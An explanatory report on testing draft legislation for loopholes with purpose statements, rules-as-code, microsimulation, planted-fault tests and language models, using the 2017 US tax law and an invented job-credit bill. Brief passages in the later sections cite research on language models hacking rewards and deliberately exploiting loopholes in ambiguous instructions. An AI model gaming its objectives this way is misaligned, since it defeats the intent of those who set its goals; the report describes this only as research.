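# Using AI to test draft legislation for loopholes before enactment

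## Loopholes and how bills are checked today

A loophole in a law is an unintended way to comply with its words while defeating its purpose. The best-known loopholes are in tax codes, but any rule that ties a burden or benefit to particular wording can have them. Testing draft legislation means looking for loopholes before the legislature votes, while closing one still takes only an edit. Lawyers and officials have always done this by reading. With software, a team can also rewrite a bill's rules as code and have a computer search them, simulate the bill on records of households or companies, or have language models (AI systems trained on text, which read and write ordinary language) look for ways around the draft. The value of these methods depends on how much current checks already catch.

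### What counts as a loophole

In his 2022 blog post *New Book*, the security technologist Bruce Schneier compares legal loopholes to software vulnerabilities. Both are things that a system permits although its designers neither expected nor wanted them. Much of what people call a loophole doesn't fit this definition, because either the rules don't permit the conduct or lawmakers wanted to allow it.

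Hemp is a current example of a possible loophole. The 2018 Farm Bill legalized hemp in the United States and defined it as cannabis with no more than 0.3 percent delta-9 THC, the plant's main intoxicant, by dry weight. The limit makes sense for a dried plant but works badly for a gummy, which weighs several grams, nearly all of it sugar. It allows a four-gram gummy to contain roughly 10 milligrams of THC, after subtracting the water. That is twice the dose in the gas-station gummy that Reed (2026) uses as an example in *THC ban takes effect in days*. Not everyone considers this a loophole, though. Mantonya (2026), in *The Hemp Loophole Was No Accident*, traces the wording to a six-year campaign in Kentucky. If the sponsors did want intoxicating products on sale, the gap was a carve-out, meaning a deliberate exception. Only intent separates a loophole from a carve-out, and legislatures seldom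 record their intent precisely enough to settle the argument.

A drafting error is a mistake in the text that need not benefit anyone. A well-known example is the "retail glitch" in the 2017 US tax law. The accountants' newsletter Tax Stringer explains that Congress merged four categories of building improvements into one, then left the merged category off the list of property that owners write off over 15 years. According to the Journal of Accountancy, shops and restaurants that refitted their interiors had to spread the cost over 39 years instead and lost the right to deduct it immediately.

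When a law is ambiguous, nobody can yet say whether it permits the conduct. The same 2017 law let some business owners claim a larger deduction if the business owned more "property." *The Games They Will Play* (Avi-Yonah, Batchelder and colleagues, 2017), a critique that thirteen tax specialists wrote while the bill was before Congress, raised the question of whether paper clips counted, since they are tangible and in theory depreciate.

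High earners in law, medicine and several other listed fields could not claim the deduction. In the final text, Congress took architects and engineers off the list. This carve-out was deliberate, but Congress left in a catch-all for businesses whose main asset is the "reputation or skill" of their people, which seemed to put most architects back under the restriction.

Evasion is illegal. Al Capone, whom a federal jury convicted of tax evasion in 1931, had hidden his income rather than found a gap in the tax law. Avoidance means arranging one's affairs lawfully to escape a duty or gain a benefit, and loopholes make much of it possible. In practice, the border between the two is less clear than these definitions suggest. *The Games They Will Play* (Kamin, Gamage and colleagues, 2019), the law-review version of the 2017 critique, uses "tax gaming" for avoidance, evasion, and the large gray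 area between them.

### Where loopholes come from

Thresholds are the most familiar source of loopholes, because a cutoff in a quantity such as income gives people a reason to get to the favorable side of it. The 2017 tax law let owners of pass-through businesses (partnerships and similar firms, whose owners pay the tax on their personal returns) deduct 20 percent of their business income. Married doctors and lawyers got the full deduction only if the couple's taxable income stayed under $315,000. Taxable income is what remains after other deductions, so a couple could earn well over that amount and still qualify.

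A bill's definitions can create loopholes just as its numbers can. Employees could not claim the deduction but partners could, so Avi-Yonah and colleagues imagined a firm's young lawyers resigning together, forming "Associates, LLC," and selling their services back to the firm. The lawyers would do the same work at the same desks, but the law would treat them as partners instead of employees.

A date in a bill can create a loophole when different rules apply before and after it. The Senate's 2017 tax bill let companies deduct the full price of equipment at once and delayed a cut in the corporate tax rate, from 35 to 20 percent, until 2019. A company that bought a $1 million machine in 2018 would save $350,000 in tax. If it sold the machine for the same price in 2019, it would owe $200,000 in tax, for an overall gain of $150,000.

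An exemption can undermine the purpose of the rule it belongs to. The 2017 tax law set a minimum tax on the foreign profits of American companies to discourage them from shifting profit abroad, but exempted a 10 percent return on their buildings and equipment there. In an example from Kamin and colleagues, a company owes no US tax on $1 million earned by a $10 million plant abroad, and would owe $210,000 if the plant were in the United States. Congress wrote the exemption deliberately, though it presumably did not want to reward companies for moving factories abroad.

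Conflicts between laws are the hardest to see from the bill alone because they also depend on older law. The 2017 bill capped the federal deduction for state and local taxes at $10,000 and left the deduction for charitable gifts uncapped. Neither provision looks defective by itself, but a state could exploit the difference by giving residents a credit against their state income tax for "donating" to the state. Residents would pay the state about the same amount and deduct it as a gift.

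### A bill's path through Congress

A bill can begin in a member's office, a federal agency or a trade association. Before introduction, it usually goes to the House or Senate Office of the Legislative Counsel, where nonpartisan attorneys turn the sponsor's instructions into statutory language. These offices now also receive drafts written with AI. The attorneys check that the text does what the sponsor asked, amends the right sections of existing law and uses its terms consistently. They will point out a problem they notice, but the sponsor decides the policy and sets the deadline.

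Bills usually get their longest review in committee, sometimes over months. Members may hold hearings, then go through the text and vote on changes in a session called markup. Committee staff know the subject, and lobbyists also read the bill, mostly looking for harm to their own clients. A committee that approves a bill publishes a report explaining each section and showing what changes in current law. The Congressional Budget Office estimates the cost, and the Joint Committee on Taxation supplies the figures for taxes. These estimators come closest to asking how people will respond, because avoidance reduces revenue. But they produce a dollar figure, which is of limited use to someone redrafting a clause, and they can be wrong about how people will respond. Avi-Yonah and colleagues believed that the 2017 estimates ignored what the states would do about the $10,000 cap.

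House rules require 72 hours between publication of a bill's text and the vote, but the majority can waive this requirement. The Senate traditionally debates and amends bills at length. However, Rebecca Kysar (2020), a tax scholar, observes that major tax laws now pass mainly through budget reconciliation, a procedure that lets a simple majority pass a budget bill after limited debate. The Senate parliamentarian closely checks whether such a bill follows the reconciliation rules. When the chambers pass different texts, a conference committee may write a single version, which each chamber then votes on as a whole. Clerks compare the final copy with what the chambers passed. The president then has ten days, excluding Sundays, to sign or veto the bill.

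The 2017 tax law went through this process quickly. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank that opposed the law, counts seven weeks from draft to signature, with no hearings on the draft after its release. The House voted on November 16 and the Senate, by 51 to 49, late at night on December 1, according to Social Science Space's *Washington and Social Science* (2017). Edward Kleinbard, a tax scholar quoted by Kamin and colleagues, complained that part of the Senate text consisted of handwritten amendments. Conferees released the final text on the evening of Friday, December 15, for votes the following week. According to the law firm Steptoe, Congress could no longer amend it except to remove provisions that broke the reconciliation rules. The parliamentarian found three such provisions, including the title, so the law is not officially called the "Tax Cuts and Jobs Act".

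The people who review a bill before enactment check its form, cost, procedure or effect on a client's interests, but nobody has the job of looking for ways to get around it.

Britain does more of its checking before a bill reaches Parliament. Nearly all major bills there come from the government, and lawyers in the Office of the Parliamentary Counsel write them on instructions from the department that will run the law. Drafters, policy officials and future enforcers can therefore work on the text together. For taxes, the government usually publishes draft clauses months ahead and asks practitioners for comments. Parliament then examines the bill in committee, where a government with a majority seldom loses a vote. Somebody could test a draft for loopholes during the long period before Parliament receives it, although the people best placed to do so are the ones who wrote it.

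### After enactment

Loopholes found after a bill passes can be fixed with another law, but the time this takes varies widely. The "grain glitch" in the 2017 law, which gave an unwarranted tax benefit to farm businesses that sold to cooperatives, came to light after passage. According to Kamin and colleagues, Congress had agreed on a fix by March 2018. The retail glitch took 27 months to fix, even though it was an admitted mistake that hurt large companies and hardly anyone defended it. BDO's *Tax Reform Errors Hurt Restaurants & Retailers* reports that more than 100 retailers and restaurants wrote to Congress about it in June 2018. The fix came on March 27, 2020, in section 2307 of a pandemic relief act, according to Bloomberg Tax's *Correcting the Retail Glitch*.

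People who benefit from a loophole defend it. In November 2025, seven years after the Farm Bill, Congress redefined hemp and set a limit of 0.4 milligrams of THC and similar compounds per container. Most of the new limits take effect on December 11, 2026. The loophole had allowed an industry to grow to $28 billion, according to ABC News' *$28B hemp THC industry fights to save itself from looming federal ban* (2026). In November 2026, Senators Tim Sheehy and Amy Klobuchar introduced a bill to regulate the products rather than ban them, according to Cannabis Business Times' *US Senators Finalize Plan to Rescue Hemp Products From Ban* (2026).

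Agencies can act sooner by writing regulations, but only within the statute. York's *Retail Glitch Awaits Congressional Fix* reports that Treasury and the IRS concluded they had no power to fix the retail glitch. They had more authority over the charitable-gift route around the $10,000 cap. In August 2018 Treasury proposed reducing the federal deduction by the value of the state credit, and it later finalized the rule. States then used another method from the 2017 critique, taxing partnerships directly, since a business can still deduct its taxes. The IRS accepted this in 2020, and more than thirty states now do it.

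Some countries also have a general anti-avoidance rule, which lets authorities or courts disregard arrangements that people make mainly to escape a law. Britain enacted a version in 2013. The nearest American equivalent is the economic substance doctrine, which Congress wrote into the tax code in 2010. It requires a transaction to change the taxpayer's position meaningfully apart from tax and to have a substantial purpose besides tax. Avi-Yonah and colleagues thought the existing American safeguards would deter the worst abuses but were "notoriously porous" and costly to enforce. Even if fully enforced, the doctrine would not reach a company that builds a real factory abroad to use the minimum-tax exemption, because the factory meaningfully changes the company's position.

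Courts are the last check. A judge who reads a law by its purpose can refuse a result that the words allow. In *Gregory v. Helvering* (1935), Evelyn Gregory had moved shares into a new company, dissolved it within days and called this a corporate reorganization, which the law taxed lightly. The Supreme Court accepted that the steps matched the statute's terms but ruled against her because the statute covered only reorganizations with some business reason. Judges do not always read laws this way. In *Gitlitz v. Commissioner* (2001), shareholders of an insolvent company used its canceled debt, which the company did not have to count as income, to enlarge their own deductions. The Court recognized the double benefit but allowed it because the statute's text permitted it. Congress changed the text the next year. Such cases take years to reach the courts, and each one settles a single arrangement.

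Before enactment, conferees can fix a loophole by changing a line of the bill. Fixing it afterward is slow, partly because Congress has to find the votes again and partly because taxpayers act on the law in the meantime. Avi-Yonah and colleagues expected well-advised taxpayers to spend 2018 creating "facts on the ground" that the IRS would find hard to undo. The agency's funding had fallen 18 percent in real terms since 2010, and it had lost over a quarter of its enforcement staff.

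### The tax professors' list

The best test of whether outsiders can find loopholes in time is that same critique, *The Games They Will Play*, by twelve law professors and a partner at the firm Proskauer Rose. They posted it on December 7, 2017, six days after the Senate vote, when the House and Senate bills were on their way to conference. They read the text as a hostile adviser would, pooled what colleagues had already noticed in articles, blog posts and emails, and did the calculations. They sorted what they found into games (planning opportunities), roadblocks (mostly conflicts with trade rules and tax treaties) and glitches, and proposed fixes for many of them. On December 18, after one weekend with the conference text, they published an update on it. Comparing the two papers gives a fair record of what happened to the main items.

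| Weakness in the December 7 paper | Conference text, which became law |
|---|---|
| Corporate alternative minimum tax kept by accident (Senate) | Removed |
| Tax on capital contributions to companies (House) | Removed |
| States swap income tax for property tax to fill the $10,000 cap | Pointless: the cap now covers both |
| Deduct equipment at 35 percent in 2018, sell at 20 percent in 2019 (Senate) | Gone: the new rate starts in 2018 |
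| Borrowing to shelter foreign profit from the minimum tax | Mostly closed |
| Employees become partners to claim the 20 percent deduction | Narrowed: couple's income limit for restricted professions cut from $500,000 to $315,000 |
| Athletes and others move their "brand" into a separate company | Unclear: new wording on reputation |
| High earners keep income inside a corporation | Still open, gain slightly smaller |
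| States use payroll taxes, gift credits or business taxes to get around the cap | Still open |
| Goods sold abroad at the low export rate, then resold in the US | Still open |
| Minimum-tax exemption rewards factories abroad | Still open |

The fix for the borrowing trick is an example of a good repair. Under the Senate bill, a company could borrow $100 at 4 percent, buy a foreign asset that earned nothing, and shield $14 of other foreign profit from the minimum tax, $10 through the exemption and $4 through the interest deduction. The conferees made the interest reduce the exemption, which cut the shield to $6. The change went slightly too far, because it also penalized companies that borrowed for other reasons.

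It is hard to tell whether the paper caused any of these fixes. The lawyer Michael Schler had raised several of the same points in print. The accidental minimum tax was already notorious because it would have wiped out the research credit for large companies, and the paper predicted that Congress would correct it. The paper also predicted that many of the largest loopholes would survive, which was mostly right. Both glitches that would have cost companies money disappeared, but the conferees closed only a few of the openings that saved taxpayers money. They left the biggest ones, including the corporate shelter, for which they added no new safeguard. Giving lawmakers an accurate list of loopholes was enough only where someone with influence also wanted the fix.

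The conferees also created new problems by letting pass-through owners qualify for the deduction based on property alone, with no employees. Daniel Shaviro showed that this can make a losing investment profitable after tax. In his example, a business with other profits borrows $100 at 7 percent to buy an asset that earns 6 percent, losing $1 a year before tax. The asset also adds $2.50 to the business's deduction, so its taxable income falls by $3.50. At a 37 percent rate, that cuts its tax by about $1.30, leaving it about $0.30 ahead.

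Neither the retail glitch nor the grain glitch appears in the December 7 paper or in the update.

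## Setting up the test

The tax professors were short of time. David Kamin, one of them, told the Center for Public Integrity about asking colleagues "to drop everything" for the critique. A legislature that tests its own draft can start earlier and decide, before running any tool, what the bill is for, which clauses to test, who would exploit them, and which existing laws to read alongside the text.

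### The example bill

These decisions are easier to follow with a bill in hand. The following one is invented:

*A company with fewer than 50 employees on December 31 receives $2,000 for each employee it hired that year.*

Its purpose is to help small companies add jobs.

Washington State has a law of this kind, which gives manufacturers and research laboratories a tax credit of $2,000 or $4,000, depending on pay, for each new job in a rural county. The state's Joint Legislative Audit and Review Committee (JLARC) reviewed the credit in *Rural County and CEZ New Jobs* (2023). It counted 1,041 jobs over six years but could not determine how many the credit had caused. The legislature had also wanted "family wage" jobs but never defined the term. More than half of the jobs paid $40,000 a year or less, and JLARC could only call the result "unclear".

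### What the bill is for

Suppose a program reports that a bakery with 12 employees hired three people and received $6,000. The example bill's text shows that the payment is lawful, but not whether the sponsors would approve of it. A loophole complies with the words of a law, so a computer can't find one by comparing results with the text alone; someone must also specify what the law is intended to do.

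*Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society* (Liu, Mou and colleagues, 2026) compares regulations to the scoring rules used to train AI models, which also set measurable targets and leave part of the intent unstated. A tool that hasn't been told the intent can still produce a long list of problems. *From Parliamentary Rhetoric to Enacted Law* (2026) reports that a language model asked to list every ambiguity in 20 Greek laws produced 312, about 16 per law. Vague wording such as "reasonable timeframe" made up the largest group, at 45 percent. Legislators often choose such wording on purpose to leave officials some judgment, and the list doesn't separate those cases from ambiguities that would let somebody get around a law.

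Human drafters already test clauses against an aim. *Legislative drafting* (2026), from Britain's Office of the Parliamentary Counsel, illustrates this with an invented exchange about a law that makes sellers of fizzy pineapple drinks report their sales. The department wants to know how popular the drinks are with the general public. The drafter points out that the clause also covers sales to other businesses, and asks whether it should. The drafter also doubts the maximum penalty of £2,000, because a large business might pay it and ignore the duty. The clause has no faults as English, and the drafter can raise both questions only by knowing the department's aim.

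A purpose statement puts that aim in writing, so that a team can judge test results against it. Washington requires one in nearly every bill that creates a tax break, though legislators can exempt a bill. According to the Washington State Legislature's *Tax preferences*, the sponsors must choose a general category, such as creating or retaining jobs, describe the purpose in more detail, and name measures of success and the data that auditors will need. JLARC's *Legislator's guide to tax preference performance statements* (2025) says that if something is left out, the legislature is legally presumed to have wanted the tax break to expire, and the auditors need not review it.

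A test before enactment could use the same parts, but the statement should also list the limits that the sponsors chose deliberately. For instance, the sponsors of the example bill intend a company with 60 employees to get nothing. If the statement left this out, a tool could report the exclusion as a fault.

The statement of purpose does not have to be in the law. *Designing purpose provisions and statements of principle*, guidance from New Zealand's Legislation Design and Advisory Committee, recommends thinking about a purpose clause early, partly because this can expose confusion about the policy and partly because the clause can serve as a benchmark for the other provisions. But it warns that an enacted purpose clause has legal effects, so vague aspirations can expose officials to lawsuits. A bill considered by the Washington State Legislature (2023) deals with this by limiting the use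 of its statement to later evaluation, so it can't be used to decide who qualifies. In Britain, according to Erskine May's *Preamble*, part of the standard guide to parliamentary procedure, public bills now rarely open with their reasons and intended effects, so a team there would probably keep the statement as a separate document.

### When the purpose is vague or disputed

Legislators sometimes leave a bill's purpose vague to win more votes. Years later, auditors have to reconstruct that purpose as best they can. JLARC's *2023 Tax Preference Performance Reviews* (2023) lists the sources its staff use, including earlier versions of the bill, testimony, floor debates, court cases and press reports. The Kansas Legislative Division of Post Audit (2023) had to do the same for a program that gives tax credits and help with student loans to people who move to rural counties. The statute didn't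 state a purpose, so the auditors inferred from testimony that the legislature wanted to counteract depopulation.

Much of that record doesn't exist while a bill is still a draft. But the sponsors are available, and asking them about concrete cases works better than asking for a definition. The British drafter asks whether a drink with only a trace of pineapple should count. Sponsors who agree on helping small companies add jobs may find they disagree about a hedge fund with 20 employees.

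Purposes also change as a bill gathers support. Georgia created its job tax credit in 1990 for its poorest areas, and only 40 counties qualified. The program now covers all 159. "Everybody else wants in," David Sjoquist, who led an audit of the program, told The Atlanta Journal-Constitution. A credit for a new job in a prosperous county is a failure under the 1990 purpose but an intended result under the later one.

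When legislators disagree about a bill's purpose, the team can write down each version and judge every result against all of them. A result that defeats every version is a loophole whichever version is used. If it defeats only one, the team should return the policy question to the legislators, because otherwise the staff who run the software would be making policy.

Some legal scholars doubt that a legislature has an intent, since its members vote for different reasons. Abbe Gluck and Lisa Bressman surveyed 137 congressional staff who work on drafting, and their results seemed to make the doubt less pressing. Manning (2015) found the survey illuminating but concluded that the doubt remains. It is a bigger problem for courts, which must settle on one meaning after the vote, than for a drafting team, which only needs a benchmark that the sponsors accept and can change it when they object. However,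 the test then measures the bill against its sponsors' purpose, which other members may not share.

### Which clauses to test

The example bill is short enough to test in full, because the only things to check are a number, a date, an amount, and the words "company", "employee" and "hired". Most bills are longer, so it makes sense to start with the thresholds, definitions, dates and exemptions that affect the most money or the heaviest duties. In *Legal Zero-Days*, Sadler and Sherburn (2025) had lawyers look for "load-bearing" clauses, where a minor change could have major consequences.

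Software can help find weak points in a bill's definitions. The ACLU (2026), an American civil liberties group, models the definitions as a graph. Each term is a point, with an arrow to every other term that its definition relies on. A term with many arrows pointing at it deserves a close look, because a flaw in its definition affects every term that relies on it. If the arrows form a loop, the definitions are circular, and a reader has no fixed place to start.

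### Who would exploit it

In Out of Control's *Red Teaming AI Legislation*, Neil Chilson, a lawyer and former Federal Trade Commission official, argues that legislatures should red-team bills, meaning attack them as an adversary would. In his critique of SB 1047, a 2024 California bill on AI safety, he chose adversaries by their incentives, including an employee with a grudge, a company that wants to slow a competitor, and an auditor who wants to follow the letter of the law and keep the client happy.

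Chilson worried most about the people who enforce the law. The bill covered "critical harm", which included damage of $500 million and other harms of "comparable severity". Chilson imagined a prosecutor calling $400 million of damage from a faulty software update comparable, then going after the richest company involved. This is overreach, where a rule covers conduct that its drafters didn't mean to cover. A test with only taxpayers and companies as adversaries will miss it.

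The adversary's resources matter as much as the motive. Under the example bill, a restaurant owner who does the payroll at night won't spend a week on a scheme worth $2,000, but an adviser can work out an elaborate plan once and sell it to hundreds of clients. The team should describe both the owner and the adviser. It should restrict them to lawful methods, because an owner who invents employees is committing fraud, and a better draft won't prevent that.

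Testers can put descriptions like these directly into a language model's prompt. The GDELT Project asked Google's Gemini to act as a sanctions expert, read a 2026 US bill on sanctions against Russia, and identify all the ways that countries could bypass or escape its effects. That prompt specified the adversary and the goal, but not the methods the adversary might use.

### Which existing laws to include

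A bill's effect usually depends on existing law. Guidance from Britain's Office of the Parliamentary Counsel (2011) lists a description of that law among the parts of a department's drafting instructions, and a test needs the same material. For the example bill, this includes at least the tax and employment laws that determine who counts as an employee, and the rules for claiming credits.

Borrowed definitions are easy to overlook. In the pineapple example, the department wants "soft drink" to have the same meaning as in the Finance Act 2017. The drafter finds that definition more elaborate than necessary and copies only the alcohol limit. If the clause had referred to the 2017 act instead, nobody could have tested it without a copy of that act.

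Sometimes the relevant law belongs to another country. The Australian constitution has barred dual citizens from Parliament since 1901. In 2017 it emerged that several members, including the deputy prime minister, were dual citizens under foreign citizenship laws, a problem nobody could have spotted from the Australian text alone. Sadler and Sherburn estimate that the disruption lasted about 18 months.

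Including everything is expensive, and a model can miss the important section in a long file. Sadler and Sherburn had lawyers cut each statute in their experiment down to the sections needed to find the fault, which they acknowledge may have made the task easier. A team testing a new bill doesn't know in advance which sections matter, so it should record what it left out.

### What each method can and cannot see

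The team can then choose its tools. In a formal check, a computer searches for a case where the coded rules break a stated property, or proves that no such case exists. Microsimulation applies the rule to each record in a sample of companies and adds up the results. The table compares both with language models.

| Method | What it needs | What it can find | What it cannot see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code and formal checks | The rules as code, and a property that should always hold | Gaps, contradictions, and exact cases that break the property | Errors in translating the law into code; anything outside the code |
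| Microsimulation | The rules as code, records of companies or people, and assumptions about how they respond | Who gains, who loses, and the total cost | Plans that the assumptions leave out |
| Language models | The text, the purpose statement, related laws, and an adversary to play | Plans that depend on wording or on several laws together | Whether a plan would hold up in court; which loopholes they missed |

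The translation into code is the weak point of the first method. According to *Hybrid AI Patterns* (2026), a guide to combining language models with rule-based software, a check can catch every fault of some kinds, such as broken syntax or terms outside an approved list. No check can catch every fault of meaning in a large set of rules, so a person must review the rules for these. *Implementing Computational Law in Wolfram Language for the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes a test in which a model from January 2024 translated four statements into code. The researchers accepted three wrong translations, including one that measured the distance to a satellite along the ground and ignored its altitude, and noticed the errors only while preparing the paper. Newer models translate better, but code that runs can still misstate the law.

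Microsimulation depends on what its designers expect people to do. Avi-Yonah and colleagues saw the same weakness in the official estimates for the 2017 tax law.

Language models need no translation and can come up with plans that nobody suggested to them. *Language Models Identify Ambiguities and Exploit Loopholes* (2025) reports that some of the strongest models recognized ambiguities and deliberately exploited them by reasoning about conflicting goals. The tests used short, artificial scenarios that were very different from a tax bill.

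### Planted faults

When a method reports no faults, the draft may be sound or the method may have missed something. A team can estimate how often the method misses faults by planting some in a copy of the text and counting how many it finds. In the example bill, a tester could delete the words "that year". The sentence would still read naturally, but a company could claim $2,000 for the same employee every year.

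In a 2025 experiment by Sadler and Sherburn, lawyers altered real statutes in their own fields, making changes that looked reasonable but stopped the laws from working as intended. Each altered statute took 3 to 10 hours to prepare, including a written explanation that served as the answer key. In one, the new definitions kept their ordinary English sense but excluded a range of conduct from the law's prohibitions. The best of six language models found only a tenth of the faults.

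Suppose drafters think there is an even chance that their bill contains a loophole, and they test it with a method that finds 6 of 10 planted faults. If the method reports nothing, the chance falls only to about 29 percent, even if the method never raises a false alarm (0.5 × 0.4 / (0.5 × 0.4 + 0.5)). With a method that finds 9 of 10, the chance would fall to about 9 percent.

Ten faults are also a small sample. A score of 6 out of 10 is compatible with a true detection rate anywhere from about 31 to 83 percent. A method that misses a quarter of all faults would still get a perfect score about 6 percent of the time.

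The team should also run the method on an unaltered text, ideally an old law that lawyers have already examined closely, to see how often it raises false alarms. Otherwise, a useless tool that flags every sentence would appear to succeed, because it would find every planted fault.

Planted faults are limited to those the team could think of. Real faults may be harder to find, so the score is probably too high. An alternative is to use real loopholes that a legislature or agency has since closed. Liu and colleagues removed the later fixes from 32 real sets of rules and checked whether their method could find the original loopholes. People actually discovered these loopholes, but a language model's training data may include descriptions of them. A new bill avoids that problem because its text is not in any model's training data.

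The person who plants the faults shouldn't run the test, and somebody must keep the altered copies away from the real bill.

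## Writing the draft as code

Formal checks and microsimulation both need the bill in a form that a computer can run. Rules as code is the practice of publishing or drafting legal rules in that form. Writing the code also tests the draft, because the programmer has to choose what the computer should do with a vague word that a reader might pass over.

### From clause to code

The coder starts by listing the bill's terms. The example bill defines none of them. For each term, the coder notes what existing law determines and what remains open.

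| Words in the bill | Questions for the coder |
|---|---|
| company | Do a parent and its subsidiaries count as one company or several? |
| employee | Do part-time staff, seasonal workers and owners on the payroll count? |
| hired | If a person leaves and returns in the same year, is that one hire or two? Do workers who arrive through a merger count? |
| that year | Which year comes first? If the bill passes in October, does it cover someone hired in March? |

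Next, the coder splits the sentence into conditions and results. Here the condition is a headcount below 50 on December 31, and the result is a payment of $2,000 for each employee hired. The headcount is taken on one day, but the payment covers hires over twelve months, so someone who joined in March and left in June adds $2,000 to the payment and nothing to the headcount.

Then the coder marks what the law leaves to judgment. The example bill has no phrase like "reasonable effort", but it still requires judgment, because whether a courier is an employee often depends on how much control the company has over the work. No formula gives the answer, so the coder shouldn't invent one. The program can take the answer as an input from a person.

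A German hospital rule illustrates the limit. Hospitals may perform certain difficult operations only if they expect to do a minimum number each year, and insurers can reject a forecast if they have "justified substantial doubts". In *Grading Executable Legal Rules Against Independent Records*, Bae (2026) examined four years of insurers' decisions and found that the share of hospital sites that fell short of the minimum but still qualified rose from 34 to 64 percent. A program that only compared each hospital with the threshold would have gotten those cases wrong.

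After these steps, the code for the example bill is short:

```python
def credit(staff_on_dec_31, names_hired):
    if staff_on_dec_31 >= 50:
        return 0
    return 2000 * len(set(names_hired))
```

The inputs are the headcount on December 31 and a list with one name for each hire. A company with 50 or more employees gets nothing. For smaller companies, `set` removes repeated names, `len` counts the rest, and the program multiplies the count by 2,000. If a café hires a cook in February, lets her go, and hires her again in October, the program pays $2,000. Without `set`, it would pay $4,000. The bill's wording favors a single payment, since the money is "for each employee", but a café with two signed contracts could argue for two. A programmer could choose either reading without noticing the ambiguity.

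### Sample cases

The last step is to run sample cases and compare each result with a reading of the text. Padhye (2024), in *AI-Driven Statutory Reasoning via Software Engineering Methods*, borrows two ways of choosing these cases from software testing. One is to choose cases so that every rule applies in at least one of them. The other is to alter a rule slightly and look for a case where the result changes. If "fewer than 50" became "50 or fewer", the result could change only for a company with exactly 50 employees, so the sample needs such a company.

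| Case | Program's result | Reading of the text |
|---|---|---|
| A bakery with 12 employees hired three people | $6,000 | $6,000 |
| A factory with exactly 50 employees hired ten | $0 | $0 |
| A café hired the same cook twice | $2,000 | $2,000, arguably $4,000 |
| A shop with ten employees hired two students, who left in August | $4,000 | $4,000 |
| A printer with 30 employees took on ten more in a merger | $20,000 or $0 | Unclear |

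The code translates the draft correctly in the shop's case, but neither job lasted past the summer, and the sponsors may not have meant to pay for such jobs. The problem in the printer's case is harder to spot because the code runs without errors. The result depends on whether somebody put the ten names on the list, so coding the draft leaves the question to a payroll office instead of resolving it.

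The team should keep a log of each open question, the clause it came from, the coder's provisional answer, and the person who must decide. Drafters and sponsors may not read Python, so the log should be in plain language. GovCMS, the Australian government's web-publishing service, found in its trials that plain-English "rules statements" helped policy staff, lawyers and developers agree on what they were coding.

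Unlike in a formal check, somebody has to think of every sample case.

### From Prolog to "Cracking the Code"

In 1986 Marek Sergot and colleagues at Imperial College London published the British Nationality Act as a logic program. They used Prolog, a language in which the programmer writes facts and rules and the computer derives what follows from them. The act suited Prolog. For example, a programmer can write almost word for word the rule that a person born in the United Kingdom is a citizen if, at the time of the birth, a parent is a citizen or has settled there.

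Since 2011, France has had OpenFisca, an open-source platform that represents tax and benefit law in code. Even a long-running translation like this can contain a mistake. Bae notes that researchers who separately coded French family benefits in Catala, a programming language for legislation, found a rule that OpenFisca had left out.

In both projects, the law was written before the code. New Zealand's Better Rules work of 2018 proposed bringing the two together. According to Digital.govt.nz's *Global coverage of our legislation as code work*, a team from several disciplines rewrote two pieces of legislation as software in three weeks. The team wanted to improve public services, not find loopholes. Pia Andrews, a member of the team, complained to Apolitical, a news site for public servants, about laws that prevent services from going online by requiring a signature, a witness or a letter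 by post.

The OECD, an organization of mostly wealthy democracies, took up the idea in 2020 with *Cracking the Code*, which proposed that governments issue an official version of their rules for computers to use. In its summary of the report, the OECD (2020) distinguishes two meanings of rules as code. The term can refer to a coded copy of existing rules, which businesses have long made for themselves, or to a deliberate way of making rules. Only coding during rulemaking can catch a fault in a bill before the vote.

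### Government programs in 2025 and 2026

The Jersey Legislative Drafting Office, which writes the Channel Island's laws, describes coding before enactment as an approach taken by New Zealand and then Australia. But the best-known New Zealand exercise worked on two laws already in force, and it couldn't change their text because only Parliament can amend an act.

Germany also began by coding existing law. Since October 2025, the state of Thuringia has tested rule-based software and AI on applications for building permits. Hesse (2026) writes in *Gesetze als Programmcode* that the ministry in charge told reporters the software had successfully checked several dozen applications. The pilot produces decisions about buildings rather than changes to the building code.

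The federal digital ministry wants to go further and have drafters map a law's logic while they write. In *Law as Code*, a ministry presentation, Schmid (2026) criticizes the current practice of reconstructing that logic from the finished text. The ministry plans to pilot "rulemapping", which turns a provision into a diagram of conditions and exceptions, and to give federal drafters the software and training for it. Hesse reports that the federal government, states and municipalities will start a three-year joint trial in early 2027.

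Austria has moved more slowly. From 2022 to 2024, the Chancellery and the University of Vienna tried to automate parts of an EU regulation on digital access to public offices. The coding again followed enactment, and Austria could not have changed the regulation on its own if the work had exposed a fault. According to News.at's *Law as Code* (2026), the OECD now lists the project as inactive. In September 2026 a parliamentary committee rejected a Green proposal for a full strategy and backed a resolution that asks the government for a report, with no deadline. Under the resolution, the written law stays binding and people still make the decisions that need discretion.

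The Netherlands has gone furthest in putting coded law into everyday use. Its Environment and Planning Act (*Omgevingswet*) comes with handmade decision models that citizens and businesses run to find out what the rules require of them, according to *From Legal Text to Executable Decision Models* (2026). In New South Wales, a website tells organizers whether a community game or trade promotion needs a permit. GovCMS recommends coding rules of this type, which have firm requirements and a definite outcome.

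These services show that agencies can run coded rules, but they are weak evidence that coding improves a draft. The most relevant evidence comes from the Australian trials, where GovCMS observed that translating policy into code often exposes ambiguities and gaps. The example bill had the same result, but the GovCMS observation is the organizers' impression, not a count of rewritten clauses.

Some of the other material is promotional. The Datatech Times' *OpenAI and Abu Dhabi launch machine-readable government platform* (2026) describes a system that converts government policy into rules for checking compliance. The outlet drafted the article from the company's announcement, so it shows only that the system was launched. *Law as Code*, from Germany's federal innovation agency SPRIND, predicts new applications and services built on coded law, but SPRIND is a sponsor. More useful evidence would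 be a bill that a team coded before the vote, with a list of the questions the coding raised and the clauses that changed as a result. The German drafting pilots could produce that.

### How well language models translate law

Coding a law by hand is slow and expensive. The US tax agency's Direct File system, which let people file their returns online, took more than two years and at least $16 million to build. A committee with a few weeks to examine a bill would need a much faster method, and language models are the obvious candidate.

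Early results were mixed. In 2024, Padhye treated the statute itself as the program instead of translating it into code. He asked Claude 3 Opus, then a leading model, whether taxable income as the US tax code defines it could be negative. The model gave the example of a retirement-age couple with $20,000 of income. Their standard deduction was more than $24,000, so subtracting it from their income gives a negative number. Padhye, who is not a lawyer, knew of no rule against this reading.

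The same model wrongly answered no when Padhye asked whether the standard deduction could ever fall from one year to the next, on the grounds that the inflation adjustment only adds to a fixed base. He then had the model calculate the deduction for random pairs of years and price levels, which soon produced a counterexample in which prices fell and the added amount shrank. The model was better at working through cases than at judging the rule in general.

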